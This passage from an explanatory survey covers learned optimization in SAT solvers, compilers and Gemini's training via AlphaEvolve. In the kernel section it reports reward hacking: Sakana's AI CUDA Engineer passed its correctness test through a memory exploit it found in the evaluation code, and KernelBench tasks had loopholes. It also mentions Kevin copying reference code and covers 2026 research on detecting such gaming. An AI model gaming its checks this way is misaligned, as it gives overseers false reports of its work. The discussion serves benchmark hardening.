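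Satsuma-iter+kissat won the regular main track with 276 problems solved, according to SAtRes' *Our FLoC 2026* (2026). The problems differ from year to year, so this is not a decline from 327. The solver combines Kissat with Satsuma, a tool by Markus Anders and colleagues that looks for symmetries in a formula before the search begins.

The five-clause example is symmetric in d and e, because swapping them leaves the formula unchanged. Any solution with e true and d false would therefore have a counterpart with d true and e false. A symmetry breaker could add the clause (d or not e), which rules out the first solution and keeps its counterpart. This saves very little work here, but it can save a huge amount on other formulas. To show that eleven pigeons don't fit into ten holes with one pigeon in each, a plain CDCL solver has to work through vast numbers of arrangements that differ only in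 which pigeon is where. The work grows exponentially with the number of holes, whatever branching heuristic the solver uses.

Symmetry breaking is riskier than a new branching heuristic because it adds clauses that don't follow from the formula. A mistake could remove every solution and make a satisfiable formula look unsatisfiable. Main-track solvers must supply certificates, so their proofs have to justify these clauses too, for instance with the kind of DRAT step that allowed the clause (d) earlier.

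Satsuma also did well in the parallel track. SAtRes, the research group behind a parallel solver called Mallob, added Satsuma to it and came first overall with 300 problems solved, against 282 for the runner-up. In 2025, by contrast, a solver that combined Satsuma with Kissat did not reach the top three in any of Codel and colleagues' main-track rankings. The regular prizes of 2026 went largely to solvers that used symmetry breaking, an idea that researchers had developed over several years. It belongs to a part of the solver outside AutoModSAT's seven functions. SATLUTION did have access to symmetry breaking, because one of its five original solvers included an older tool for it.

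The language-model systems also relied heavily on human work. AE-Kissat-MAB is an edited version of Kissat, and most of SATLUTION's starting solvers were versions of Kissat too. The University of Freiburg's *FLoC 2026 Olympics Medals* reports that the competition honoured Armin Biere, Kissat's lead developer, in 2026 for open-source solvers that had "formed the basis of many SAT Competition winners".

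### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026 by each producing a new 3-SAT algorithm whose worst-case running time grows more slowly than exponentially with the number of variables. This limit is proved for every 3-SAT formula, whereas a better heuristic makes a solver faster on the formulas people have tested, with no guarantee for others. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated from OpenAI's figures that its algorithm is an exhaustive search on every formula with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses. The observable universe contains about 2^266 atoms, so OpenAI's algorithm would not help a solver like Kissat on any formula that fits in a computer. Szeider also found that the weaker theorem in OpenAI's Lean file still states a bound below exponential time, which is enough to refute the hypothesis.

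## Compilers with learned optimization rules

The program a compiler outputs has to behave like the original on every input, which is much harder to check than a SAT solver's answer. Researchers have therefore mostly used learned heuristics to choose among rewrites that people have already written and tested, though some recent systems write new machine code.

Much of this work uses LLVM, the open-source toolkit behind Clang, a popular compiler for C and C++. Clang translates source code into an intermediate representation (IR), a simple language that is mostly independent of the processor. A series of programs called passes then rewrites the IR, and a final stage turns the result into machine code.

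### What a compiler decides by heuristic

Inlining, one of the most important decisions, replaces a function call with a copy of the function's body. Suppose the body takes 8 instructions and each call takes 3. If the program calls the function from one place, inlining it and deleting the original cuts the total from 11 instructions to 8. If the program calls it from five places, inlining raises the total from 23 to 40. But if every call passes a constant, later passes may work out the results in advance and shrink each copy to a single instruction, for a total of 5. The compiler must decide before those passes run, and each decision can affect the next. No known method quickly finds the best set of decisions for every program.

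Compilers also use heuristics to decide which values to keep in registers, the processor's small set of fast storage slots, and in what order to run the passes. *The Next 700 ML-Enabled Compiler Optimizations* (2023) connects LLVM to learned models for inlining, register use, pass order and loop splitting. *Compiler-R1* (2025) trained a language model to choose passes and their order. The compiled programs had on average 8.46 per cent fewer IR instructions than those from LLVM's standard setting for small code, though fewer IR instructions do not always mean a smaller or faster program.

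All these heuristics choose among rewrites that are supposed to preserve the program's meaning. If the rewrites are correct, a bad choice can make the program slow or large but not wrong, just as a bad branching heuristic can't change a SAT solver's answer. A system that writes new code or new rewrites lacks this protection, because what it writes may change the program's meaning.

### MLGO: a neural network inside LLVM

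In *MLGO* (2021), Trofin, Lin and colleagues at Google replaced LLVM's hand-written rule for inlining with a small neural network. They state their principle as "we replace heuristics, not semantics-preserving code". LLVM's existing code still determines whether inlining a call is allowed and carries it out. The network only outputs yes or no on whether to inline the call, using 11 numbers such as how many places call the function and how many of the call's inputs are constants.

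Nobody knows the right answer for each call, so the network learned by trial and error, with the aim of making programs smaller:

1. The researchers first trained the network to imitate LLVM's own rule, so that it started from sensible decisions.
2. LLVM compiled a sample of code with the network in charge and some randomness added, to try out alternatives.
3. The training program compared the size of each compiled file with its size under the old rule.
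4. It adjusted the network to make the decisions behind unusually small files more likely, and the cycle began again.

In its simplest form, the adjustment moves the network's parameters in the direction

(R − B) × Σ ∇ log π(a | s)

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the network makes decision a in situation s, and the sum covers every decision in the file. R is the size reduction the network achieved, and B is the reduction under the old rule. When R is larger than B, all the decisions in the file become more likely, including any bad ones. The method can't credit decisions individually, because the final size is known only after later passes have run.

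This method cut the code size of a Google search application by 4.95 per cent after about 12 hours of training. Trofin and colleagues also tried evolution strategies, which make random changes to the whole network and move towards those that work. These cut code size by 3.74 per cent with the same network, after 60 hours on nearly five times as many parallel jobs, and by 5.94 per cent with a deeper network after 150 hours. The trained networks also shrank programs they had not trained on, including Clang. Four months later, when both the programs and LLVM had changed, the networks still reduced code size, but by somewhat less.

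The 2021 paper gives no results for the speed of the compiled code, which is noisier and takes more resources to measure than its size. The network made compilation about 1 per cent slower.

By 2025, Google was using a neural network to reduce code size through inlining in Chrome on Android and in some of its cloud systems. The network does not learn during compilation, so the same source code always gives the same program. The loop is open because a better inliner does not improve the training method.

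### Magellan: rules that people can read

*Magellan* (Chen, Novikov and colleagues, 2026) replaces the neural network with ordinary C++ code. The system uses AlphaEvolve, in which language models rewrite a program and an evolutionary search keeps the best versions. A Gemini model writes an inlining rule, and in some runs it leaves certain numbers for a separate tuning program to set. Magellan then builds LLVM with the new rule, compiles a large application and measures the result.

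The search began with a rule that never inlined anything. When the model could use only 38 ready-made measurements of the code, its best rule after a day and a half made the application 4.27 per cent smaller than LLVM's hand-written rule did. When the model could inspect the program in any way LLVM allows, it started worse but reached 5.23 per cent. Adding the tuning program brought the gain above 5 per cent in about five hours, partly because the tuning program can try new numbers without new code. More than 65 per cent of the candidates were invalid without the tuning program, compared with 13 per cent with it.

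The best rule for size has 143 lines, compared with 2,115 for LLVM's, although LLVM's rule also has to handle speed. The shorter rule readily inlines functions with a single caller, because the compiler can then delete the original, as in the cut from 11 instructions to 8.

The evolved rule shrank more than ten other Google programs by an average of 8.79 per cent, only slightly more than the 8.52 per cent achieved by the neural network already in use. The main benefit of the evolved rule is that engineers can read and maintain it.

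Speed was harder to improve. Chen and colleagues used Clang itself as the test program, built with LLVM's strongest settings and a record of which parts of the code run most often. Gemini 2.5 Pro started from no inlining, and after 60 rounds its best rule still left Clang 2.4 per cent slower than LLVM's rule did. From the same start, the newer Gemini 3 Pro failed to beat LLVM's rule in 100 rounds, which took about a week. When the researchers instead started it from the older model's best rule, it found one that beat LLVM's by 0.61 per cent.

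This looks like compounding, since an earlier gain made a later one possible. But the successful run started with the results of 60 earlier rounds of search, so the search budgets were unequal. The search had also used Clang to score its candidates, so the 0.61 per cent is not a held-out result.

In one test on register allocation, the search produced a rule that gave every value the same priority, so LLVM handled values in the order they arrived. This rule came within 0.15 per cent of LLVM's elaborate hand-written one, which suggests that the hand-written rule did little for that application.

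Chen and colleagues argue that the compiler's output is always correct, because LLVM checks whether inlining is legal before it consults the evolved rule. That holds if the rule only returns yes or no. MLGO's network can't do anything else, but an evolved rule is C++ code running inside the compiler, so a bug in it could change the program being compiled. Both rules printed in the paper read the program without changing it.

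### AlphaDev: new machine code for sorting

Google DeepMind's AlphaDev writes new code instead of choosing among existing rewrites. In *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning*, Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues (2023) used it to write routines that sort a few numbers. Large sorting programs split long lists into short ones and call such routines repeatedly.

AlphaDev treats writing a sorting program as a game in which each move adds one processor instruction. Like AlphaZero, it uses a neural network to guide a tree search. The reward depends on how many test inputs the program sorts correctly and on the program's length or speed. For sorting three numbers, AlphaDev found a program with 17 instructions, compared with 18 in the best human version. It matched the human version at 28 instructions for four numbers, and needed 42 instead of 46 for five.

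One of the savings removes a comparison that earlier steps have made unnecessary. Near the end of a three-number sort, the old code computed the smallest of A, B and C. An earlier step has already ensured that B is no larger than C, so the smaller of A and B is enough. With A = 3, B = 2 and C = 1, the shortened code would output 2, 2, 3, but the earlier step prevents this input from reaching it. A change like this is correct only in its context, so it has to be tested as part of the whole program.

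For short sorts, such a test can cover every case and so prove the routine correct. These routines only compare and move numbers, so only the relative order of the inputs matters. Three numbers have 13 possible orders, counting ties, and six have 4,683. Mankowitz and colleagues proved that for programs of this type it is enough to test every sequence of 0s and 1s, which cuts the tests for six numbers to 64.

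Not all of AlphaDev's other results have this guarantee. For example, it wrote a routine that decodes numbers in a Google data format about three times as fast as the human version on single values. The correctness test used 80 inputs chosen to cover common cases. The format can encode billions of numbers, so the test could have missed a rare error.

The researchers translated the sorting routines into C++ and submitted them to LLVM's standard library, which accepted them. It was the first change to that part of the library in over a decade. The gains were large for short lists and small for long ones:

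| Processor and type of number | Change in time, 5 numbers | Change in time, 262,144 numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Intel Skylake, 32-bit integers | −71% | −1.0% |
| Intel Skylake, decimals | −71% | +1.2% |
| ARMv8, 32-bit integers | −61% | −1.7% |
| AMD Zen 2, 64-bit integers | −74% | −2.8% |

AlphaDev's discoveries can explain only a small part of the 70 per cent gains. The library's routine for sorting five numbers has 43 instructions, 3 fewer than the best human version. Most of the gain probably came from removing branches, the points where a processor has to predict which instruction comes next. Programmers already knew how to sort a few numbers without branches, but the library's old code used them.

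Two other comparisons reduce AlphaDev's lead. When Mankowitz and colleagues started an older random search method from a good human program, it matched AlphaDev on all three fixed-length sorts with less computing, but did worse on routines that handle lists of varying length. *Shorter and faster than Sort3AlphaDev* (2023) presents a plain C++ routine that sorts three numbers and compiles to 18 instructions. In single timing runs, AlphaDev's 17-instruction routine took 6 per cent longer than the C++ routine with one compiler and 24 per cent longer with another.

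### Checking new code with Alive2

Language models that write machine code often get it wrong. In *QiMeng-NeuComBack* (2025), the best untuned model translated IR into correct machine code in 45.7 per cent of cases and beat a standard compiler's strongest setting in 21.85 per cent. *Improving Assembly Code Performance with Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained a model whose programs passed 96 per cent of tests and ran on average 1.47 times as fast as those from the compiler GCC. But passing tests does not prove that a program is correct, because most programs cannot be tested exhaustively. According to *LLM-VeriOpt* (Fang, Kang and colleagues, 2026), the model also needed GCC's optimized code as a starting point, and its accuracy fell to zero without it.

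Translation validation is a stronger check. A validator compares one program before and after a rewrite, so the compiler doesn't have to be proved correct for all programs. *Foundational Refinement Proofs for EVM Bytecode, at the Price of Tokens* (2026) recounts that Tristan and Leroy built validators for CompCert, a C compiler with a mathematical proof of correctness, and proved the validators correct too. CompCert could then run an unproved optimization without weakening its correctness guarantee.

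Alive2 is the usual validator for LLVM. For every input on which the original program's behaviour is defined, it checks that the new version gives the same result and does not introduce undefined behaviour (*Leveraging Large Language Models for Generalizing Peephole Optimizations*, 2026).

A rewrite that replaces the test x + 1 > x with "true" is wrong for an unsigned 32-bit integer, because adding 1 to the largest possible value gives 0. It fails on only one input in about 4.3 billion, so random tests would almost certainly miss the error. Alive2 writes a formula that is satisfiable only if the two versions differ on some input, then passes it to the solver Z3, which can find the exception without trying every value. If the formula is unsatisfiable, no such input exists.

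Fang and colleagues used Alive2 to train a language model with 3 billion parameters to do the job of instcombine, an LLVM pass that simplifies short runs of instructions. Before training, 73 per cent of the model's outputs passed Alive2's check, but most of those were copies of the input. Rewarding correctness alone would have encouraged this copying, so the researchers also rewarded similarity to LLVM's optimized code and, in the last stage of training, estimated speed.

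On 4,386 functions kept out of training, 89.9 per cent of the trained model's outputs passed the check, and only 1.5 per cent were copies. When a check failed, the system kept the original code, so the model's mistakes could limit the speedup but not make the code incorrect. By LLVM's estimates of instruction times, the results ran 2.30 times as fast as unoptimized code, compared with 2.39 times for instcombine. Choosing the better of the two for each function gave a 17 per cent gain over instcombine alone.

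The test set appears to have included only functions for which Alive2 had already verified instcombine's output, so the pass rate on ordinary code could be lower. The model is also slow, taking 7 to 10 seconds per function on one graphics card, or 9 to 12 hours for the whole test set.

A language model can instead add a new rewrite to LLVM's source code, so that the compiler can apply it afterwards without running the model. *Can Coding Agents Implement Missed Compiler Optimizations?* (2026) tests coding agents on this task. LLVM's developers use Alive2 to check that such rewrites are correct, but they can reject a correct one if it complicates the compiler without making programs meaningfully faster.

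Alive2 has also found mistakes in handwritten rewrites. Fang and colleagues say that it is "quite common" for instcombine to produce code that Alive2 can prove wrong. This weakens the safety argument for MLGO and Magellan, because a new inlining rule can lead LLVM to apply a faulty rewrite where the old rule would not have.

### What a bounded check leaves open

Alive2 checks loops only up to a fixed number of iterations. Suppose a language model rewrites a loop that adds up a list, and the new version ignores everything after the eighth number. If Alive2 checks only eight iterations, it finds no difference and accepts the rewrite. Raising the limit to sixteen would catch this mistake but not one that starts at the seventeenth number.

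Fang and colleagues found a couple of wrong verdicts in their tests, probably for this reason. They think such errors were rare because instcombine does not restructure loops. A model trained to speed up loops would be at greater risk, since training would reinforce every bad rewrite that got past the limit. In a similar way, a flaw in the checking software let false Lean proofs into DeepSeek's training.

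Alive2 also compares one function at a time, and only in IR, so it can't detect mistakes in the final translation to machine code. For some functions it can't determine whether a rewrite is correct, and a conservative compiler then has to discard the rewrite even if it was correct. *Compiler-Runtime Co-operative Chain of Verification for LLM-Based Code Optimization* (2026) argues that this limited coverage prevents compilers from making full use of language models.

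A proof by induction can cover any number of loop iterations, but someone has to find it. The method in *LLVM Translation Validation Automated with Large Language Models and Lean* (2026) could remove the limit on how many iterations can be checked if its language models can find such proofs.

### The compiler that compiles itself

Most compilers can compile their own source code, which makes them an old test case for runaway self-improvement. Suppose programmers add an optimization to a compiler's source code, and it cuts the running time of every compiled program by 20 per cent.

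1. The old compiler compiles the new source code. The result, compiler A, contains the optimization but has not benefited from it. It takes 100 seconds to compile the same source code.
2. Compiler A does so, and the result is compiler B. It does the same job in 80 seconds.
3. Compiler B compiles the source code again. Because A and B come from the same source code, they produce the same output, so the result is another copy of B.

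In *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008), Yudkowsky writes that a compiler that optimizes its own code "speeds itself up once", like an investor who buys a single bond and never reinvests the interest. In a comment under the post, he adds that feeding a process its own output does not lead to continued gains if that output is "flat or bounded".

The argument assumes that a faster compiler produces the same code as a slower one. This may not hold for a compiler that searches for good code until a time limit, because extra speed would let it search further. Suppose the first 20 per cent gain allows enough extra search for another 2 per cent, which allows another 0.2 per cent, and so on. The process compounds because each gain makes the next possible, but the total never exceeds about 22.2 per cent.

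A learned inliner trained on the compiler's own source code can produce gains more than once, because each round of learning changes the inlining rule and the next compiler can then produce different code. Whether those gains compound depends on whether a faster compiler helps to find the next rule.

Rebuilding the researchers' own tools with the learned rules could speed up the search a little, because both MLGO and Magellan spend much of their time compiling. MLGO's network, however, made compilation about 1 per cent slower. Magellan's rule for speed is a better test because the search selected it for making Clang faster. With tools rebuilt using that rule, a week-long search would finish at most about an hour sooner, leaving time for 0.6 per cent more trials. Even if gains grew in proportion to the number of trials, a next gain of 0.61 per cent would become 0.614 per cent.

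A faster Clang does not make the Gemini models any better at proposing rules. A compiler could affect them more directly if it compiled the software that trains them. Chen and colleagues also tried Magellan on a task from XLA, a compiler for machine-learning programs. The task was to choose the most efficient of many equivalent versions of a computation. The evolved rule did 7 per cent better than hand-written rules by the task's own measure of efficiency, but Chen and colleagues do not report whether it made any model train faster.

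## AlphaEvolve and the speeding up of a model's own training

AlphaEvolve, the system that wrote Magellan's compiler rules, has also cut the training time of Google's Gemini models by 1 per cent. Gemini models write AlphaEvolve's proposals, so the system has sped up the production of its own successors.

### How the loop works

In *AlphaEvolve*, Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) describe a system that improves almost any program whose results a computer can score. A person supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change and writes an evaluator that runs the program and returns one or more scores. AlphaEvolve then repeats these steps:

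1. It picks a parent program from a database of earlier versions, along with a few others to serve as inspiration.
2. It builds a prompt from these programs, their scores and any background the person has supplied.
3. A Gemini model replies with edits to the parent program.
4. AlphaEvolve applies the edits and runs the evaluator on the new version.
5. If the new version looks promising, it goes into the database with its scores.

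*Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) adds that the system returns only correct, high-scoring programs to the database. The database also keeps a variety of programs, because one that scores slightly lower may lead to a better one later.

AlphaEvolve, the 2025 system, used two models. Gemini 2.0 Flash produced many ideas quickly, and the slower Gemini 2.0 Pro produced fewer but better ones. A single evaluation can take 100 hours of computing, so the evaluator can first run tests that need little computing and drop weak candidates early.

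Novikov and colleagues tested which parts of the system mattered by removing them one at a time. On a matrix multiplication problem, results were worse when every prompt contained only the original program, and when a single small model wrote all the edits. AlphaEvolve can also evolve the instructions in its own prompts, which changes part of the system that produces the improvements, and results were worse with this turned off. Each test had only three runs, and none of the tests measured whether instructions evolved on one problem would speed up work on the next.

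For many mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve evolves a search heuristic instead of the answer. Each candidate heuristic gets a fixed time, such as 1,000 seconds, to improve on the best answer so far. Early heuristics made large gains from poor starting points, and later ones made fine adjustments. AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593 spheres that all touch a central sphere of the same size in 11 dimensions, one more than the previous record. The heuristic doesn't have to be reliable, because the evaluator can check the arrangement.

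People still have to write the evaluator, which can be slow. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve for mathematics, found that experts spent many months working out which constraints and rewards would lead the system to valid solutions.

### Why tiling is a search problem

A kernel here is a small program that carries out one operation on a graphics processor (GPU) or on one of Google's own AI chips (TPUs). It is unrelated to Lean's kernel. Training a language model consists largely of running a few kernels repeatedly, and matrix multiplication is among the most important.

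Suppose a kernel multiplies two tables of numbers, each with 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns. Each entry in the result combines one row of the first table with one column of the second, or 2,048 numbers. Fetching those numbers separately for each of the million or so entries would take about 2.1 billion fetches from the chip's main memory, and the chip would spend most of its time waiting. If the kernel instead computes the result in tiles of 128 by 128 entries, it can fetch the 128 rows and 128 columns for each tile once and use each number 128 times, which cuts the total to about 17 million fetches.

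Larger tiles save more fetches, but they need more of the chip's small, fast memory and may not divide the table evenly. A kernel needs three tiles of 512 to cover 1,100 rows, and those tiles have room for 1,536, so 28 per cent of the space is wasted. Nine tiles of 128 waste less than 5 per cent. A matrix multiplication has three tile dimensions to set. Eight possible sizes for each would give 512 combinations for every shape of table, and the best choice also depends on the chip, the compiler and the surrounding operations.

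Engineers can time many combinations of tile sizes for each shape, but they have to do it again whenever the shapes change. A heuristic can instead pick tile sizes immediately, based on the shape. Google's engineers had written one by hand, and Novikov and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to improve it. They collected shapes needed by real users of the kernel, gave AlphaEvolve half of them and kept the other half for testing. The evaluator measured running time on real TPUs.

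The new heuristic made the kernel 23 per cent faster than the engineers' version, averaged over all the kernels, and Gemini's total training time fell by 1 per cent. The paper gives no separate speedup for the shapes kept for testing. It also says that engineering time fell from "several months" to days. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), the announcement published with the paper, says the work had previously taken weeks.

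The heuristic only chooses how to divide the work, so it can't change the mathematical operation, although adding numbers in a different order can change the last digits through rounding. An inlining rule has the same kind of protection when LLVM's own code carries out the rewrite.

### What a 1 per cent saving can lead to

The two percentages reveal how much of the training time this kernel took. A kernel that runs 1.23 times as fast finishes in 1/1.23 of the time, a reduction of 18.7 per cent. If that saved 1 per cent of the whole, the kernel's original share was

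0.01 / 0.187 ≈ 5.3 per cent

If "23 per cent" instead means that the running time fell by 23 per cent, the kernel's share of training time was 4.3 per cent. Because the 1 per cent is rounded, the true share could be from about 2 to 8 per cent, but 5 per cent is a reasonable estimate. By Amdahl's law, even an infinitely fast kernel would therefore save only about 5 per cent of Gemini's training time.

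The limit also shrinks the value of repeated gains. Suppose a training run takes 100 hours, and AlphaEvolve speeds up the same kernel by 23 per cent again and again:

| Number of speed-ups | Hours spent on the kernel | Total hours |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.3 | 100.0 |
| 1 | 4.3 | 99.0 |
| 2 | 3.5 | 98.2 |
| 3 | 2.9 | 97.5 |
| 10 | 0.7 | 95.3 |
| No limit | 0.0 | 94.7 |

In practice, the second speed-up would also be harder to find than the first, because the kernel can't run faster than the chip allows. To keep saving time, AlphaEvolve would have to speed up other parts of training. If it made every part 23 per cent faster, training time would fall by about 19 per cent.

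Novikov and colleagues call the gains so far "moderate" and say that the feedback loops for improving the next version of AlphaEvolve take months. The search for a tiling heuristic took only days, so most of each cycle is presumably spent deploying the result and training the next model. If there were two cycles a year and each cut training time by 1 per cent, halving the training time would take about 35 years. Google could shorten this by optimising many kernels at once, but that would require more computing power and more evaluators.

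A shorter training run makes the same Gemini model available slightly sooner, or leaves room for about 1 per cent more training, which would make almost no difference to its ability to propose edits. AlphaEvolve does therefore feed back into the model it uses, but the effect is very small. Any larger improvement in the next Gemini would come mostly from new data, more computing and work by Google's researchers, so a better AlphaEvolve a year later would not be evidence that the kernel gain had compounded.

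Novikov and colleagues suggest a more direct route, training the next Gemini on what AlphaEvolve achieves so that the model learns to produce such results without the long search. They expect this would probably improve the next AlphaEvolve too. The gains could then compound in the sense used here, because each round would pass on skill as well as saved time. They report no test of this idea.

### Scheduling, attention and chip circuits

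AlphaEvolve's largest measured effect on Google's computing supply came from a scheduling rule. Google's cluster manager, Borg, assigns jobs to machines, and each job needs some processor capacity and some memory. If a machine runs out of one while it still has plenty of the other, what remains is stranded. AlphaEvolve started from the rule in use and evolved a new one that scores each machine by

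−(c + m + m/c + c/m)

Here c is the share of the machine's free processor capacity that the job would take, and m is the share of its free memory. Borg picks the machine with the highest score. For a job that needs 2 processors and 8 gigabytes of memory, a machine with 4 processors and 16 gigabytes free has both shares at 0.5 and a score of −3. A machine with 4 processors and 80 gigabytes free has a memory share of only 0.1 and a score of −5.8. Borg would pick the first machine, which avoids using up the second machine's processors while most of its memory is unused.

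The researchers scored candidate rules in a simulator fed with past workloads, then tested the winner on recent workloads that hadn't been used to choose it. Google put the rule into use across all its data centres, where it has recovered an average of 0.7 per cent of the company's computing resources. The evidence for this gain is strong, since measurements on the real machines agreed with the simulator. The rule can't send a job to a machine that can't run it, because Borg rules out such machines before the rule is applied. Novikov and colleagues preferred the formula to a neural network partly because engineers can read and debug it. The 0.7 per cent is a one-off gain, like that of the self-compiling compiler.

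In another project, AlphaEvolve rewrote code directly instead of choosing among safe options. It edited the intermediate code that the XLA compiler produces for FlashAttention, a widely used kernel for attention, the operation by which a language model relates each token to the others. The kernel became 32 per cent faster, or "up to" 32.5 per cent according to Google DeepMind, and the code that prepares its inputs and outputs became 15 per cent faster. During the search, the evaluator compared every version with the original on random inputs. Human experts then confirmed that the final version was correct for all possible inputs. The gain applies to one configuration of a model that was already trained and in use, so it did not shorten training.

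AlphaEvolve also simplified an arithmetic circuit in a future TPU by removing unnecessary bits. TPU designers checked that the circuit still worked correctly. The change may have brought no practical gain, because Novikov and colleagues acknowledge that the software used later in chip design independently found the same improvement. Any speedup in a model's training would also take a long time to arrive, since designing a new chip often takes years.

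A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reported that AlphaEvolve had become a regular tool in TPU design. In two days it found better rules for what a cache should discard, a task that had previously taken people months. It also cut by 20 per cent the extra writing that Google's Spanner database does when it reorganises stored data. New compiler strategies made software nearly 9 per cent smaller, which is probably the same result as Magellan's 8.79 per cent.

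The update gives no new figure for Gemini's training time, so the 1 per cent from 2025 remains the only one. Some customers report much larger gains. The payments company Klarna doubled the training speed of one of its largest models, and the software company Schrödinger now trains and runs its models of atomic forces about four times as fast. Google DeepMind doesn't say how well engineers had tuned these programs beforehand. The programs may have had more room for improvement than Gemini's training code, which a large team had worked on for years.

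AlphaEvolve has been generally available to Google Cloud customers since July 2026, according to an update to a post by Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025). As a result, many more people can now write evaluators for it.

### The AI CUDA Engineer

Sakana AI, a Japanese start-up, announced far larger speed-ups in February 2025. Its system, the AI CUDA Engineer, wrote kernels in CUDA, Nvidia's language for programming GPUs. *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) describes how language models translated an operation written in PyTorch, a popular machine-learning library, into a kernel. An evolutionary search then looked for faster versions. The system also kept an archive of successful kernels to use as examples on new tasks, so that one gain could help with the next.

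The researchers tested it on KernelBench, a set of 250 tasks from Stanford. It matched or beat PyTorch on 186 of them, with a median speed-up of 1.52 times on those tasks. In its announcement, however, Sakana emphasised speed-ups of 10 to 100 times.

Some of the speedups reported for Sakana's AI CUDA Engineer were false. Clark (2025) reports in *Import AI 401* that a Twitter user examined the published kernels and found that some had bypassed the correctness test. Sakana confirmed this in a statement quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*. The system had found a "memory exploit" in the evaluation code and other loopholes in the benchmark's tasks. Sakana apologised, strengthened its tests and said it would revise its results.

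*KernelBench v0.1*, from Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab, describes a common memory exploit. The evaluator first runs the PyTorch version to get the right answer, then runs the new kernel. If the new kernel does nothing, the evaluator may read its "output" from the memory where the right answer is still stored. The kernel then passes the test in almost no time. An evolutionary search will favour such a kernel over every kernel that does the computation, and an archive could carry the exploit over to later tasks.

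Other false speed-ups came from kernels that gave the right answers. *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, the follow-up by Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025), includes one that ran 124 times as fast as PyTorch. The task ended with a softmax, which turns a list of numbers into shares that add up to 1. Each list had only one number, so its share was always 1. The kernel skipped the long calculation before the softmax and output the constant. It would have passed formal verification, because the fault was in the task.

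A second kernel multiplied a diagonal matrix, which has zeros everywhere off its main diagonal, by another matrix, and ran 51 times as fast as PyTorch. The PyTorch version carried out the full multiplication, zeros included, while the kernel multiplied each row by one number. Any competent programmer would do the same, so most of the speed-up came from the inefficiency of the PyTorch version.

Lange and colleagues found faults in nearly 90 of the 200 tasks in KernelBench's first two levels. Across all 200, kernels from a newer version of their system ran on average 3.13 times as fast as PyTorch's standard kernels. Without the faulty tasks, the average fell to 1.49 times as fast. That is still a gain, and each kernel cost about $5 in model fees. But if 1.49 is the accurate figure, more than two thirds of the apparent improvement (1.64 of 2.13) came from tasks that did not measure what they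 were meant to.

### How kernel benchmarks changed

KernelBench's maintainers at Stanford responded with a revised version. Many of the original tasks took only microseconds, so the fixed time needed to start a kernel could hide the difference between a good one and a bad one. The maintainers enlarged these tasks until each took 1 to 15 milliseconds on an Nvidia H100. They also repaired tasks whose answers were constant or close to zero, and added an option to test kernels on more varied random numbers. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had earlier removed 43 tasks from its own copy of the benchmark, but the maintainers kept some of these because real programs contain similar operations.

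The revision also recommends comparing every result with the hardware's physical limit. Multiplying two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices takes about 137 billion operations. An H100 can perform at most about 990 trillion operations a second at the precision in question, so the job needs at least 0.138 milliseconds. A kernel that seems to finish sooner must have skipped some of the work. This test catches even tricks nobody has thought of, but only when the claimed speed is impossible, so a kernel that skips half the work and runs at a believable speed would pass.

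Sakana's new benchmark, robust-kbench, tests each kernel with several input shapes and starting values, and measures running time in more than one way. On it, Lange and colleagues reported speed-ups of up to 2.5 times for the forward pass, in which a network computes its output. Gains were smaller for the backward pass, which computes how to adjust the network and is needed only in training. Some kernels also lost their advantage on input shapes that the search had not used. Both results suggest caution about assuming that speed-ups on kernel benchmarks will carry over to training large models.

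The researchers also had language models inspect new kernels before running them. Between 80 and 85 per cent of the forward-pass kernels that passed inspection were valid, compared with 55 to 70 per cent without inspection. This saved computing time, but the inspecting models were right only about 73 to 82 per cent of the time, so they did not replace the tests on real hardware.

As with DeepSeek's false proofs, gaming a score does more harm when the score also trains a model. In *Kevin* (2025), a model trained on 180 KernelBench tasks often tried to copy the PyTorch version instead of writing a kernel, so its developers added strict rules to reject such answers. With these rules in place, the share of correct kernels rose from 56 to 82 per cent during training.

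Research in 2026 has turned to measuring and preventing such gaming more systematically. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* examines thousands of attempts by three leading models at kernel and algorithm problems, and scores the results on realistic tasks the agents had no access to. In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) studied five benchmarks for agents that work at the command line. Leading models could game 323 of the 1,968 tasks, or 16 per cent, given only the task description. Their remedy automates the search for loopholes as well, using a "hacker" that attacks each test and a "fixer" that repairs it.

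## Neural architecture search and optimizers that train themselves

AlphaEvolve shortened Gemini's training by speeding up a fixed calculation, while other programs change the calculation itself. Neural architecture search looks for a better layout for a network, and optimizer search looks for a better rule for adjusting the network's weights, the numbers it learns in training. Some optimizers are themselves neural networks, so one can train the next, which is the closest that machine-learning design comes to a closed loop.

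### How architecture search works

An architecture search needs a space of allowed designs, a strategy for choosing which to try, and an estimate of how good each one is. Networks that read text one word at a time used to repeat a small unit called a cell. Suppose a cell has two nodes that each apply one of four functions. The first node takes the cell's input, and the second takes either that input or the first node's output. That gives 4 × 2 × 4 = 32 designs, which is few enough to train them all, but with twelve nodes there are about eight quadrillion.

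In *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, Zoph and Le (2016) trained a small network, called the controller, to write each network design as a list of choices, such as the size and number of each layer's filters, which are small pattern detectors that slide across an image. The system trained each proposed network and measured its accuracy on 5,000 images kept out of training. It then adjusted the controller so that choices that led to above-average results became more likely, as with Google's learned inliner.

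Zoph and Le ran this on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, training up to 800 networks at once on 800 graphics processors. After 12,800 designs, their best network got 3.65 per cent of the test images wrong, while a comparable hand-designed network got 3.74 per cent wrong, a difference of nine images out of 10,000. Another hand-designed network got only 3.46 per cent wrong, but Zoph and Le did not consider the comparison exact because that network used 1-by-1 filters to reduce its number of parameters and theirs did not. The controller's own design had an error of 4.47 per cent until the researchers added 40 filters to every layer.

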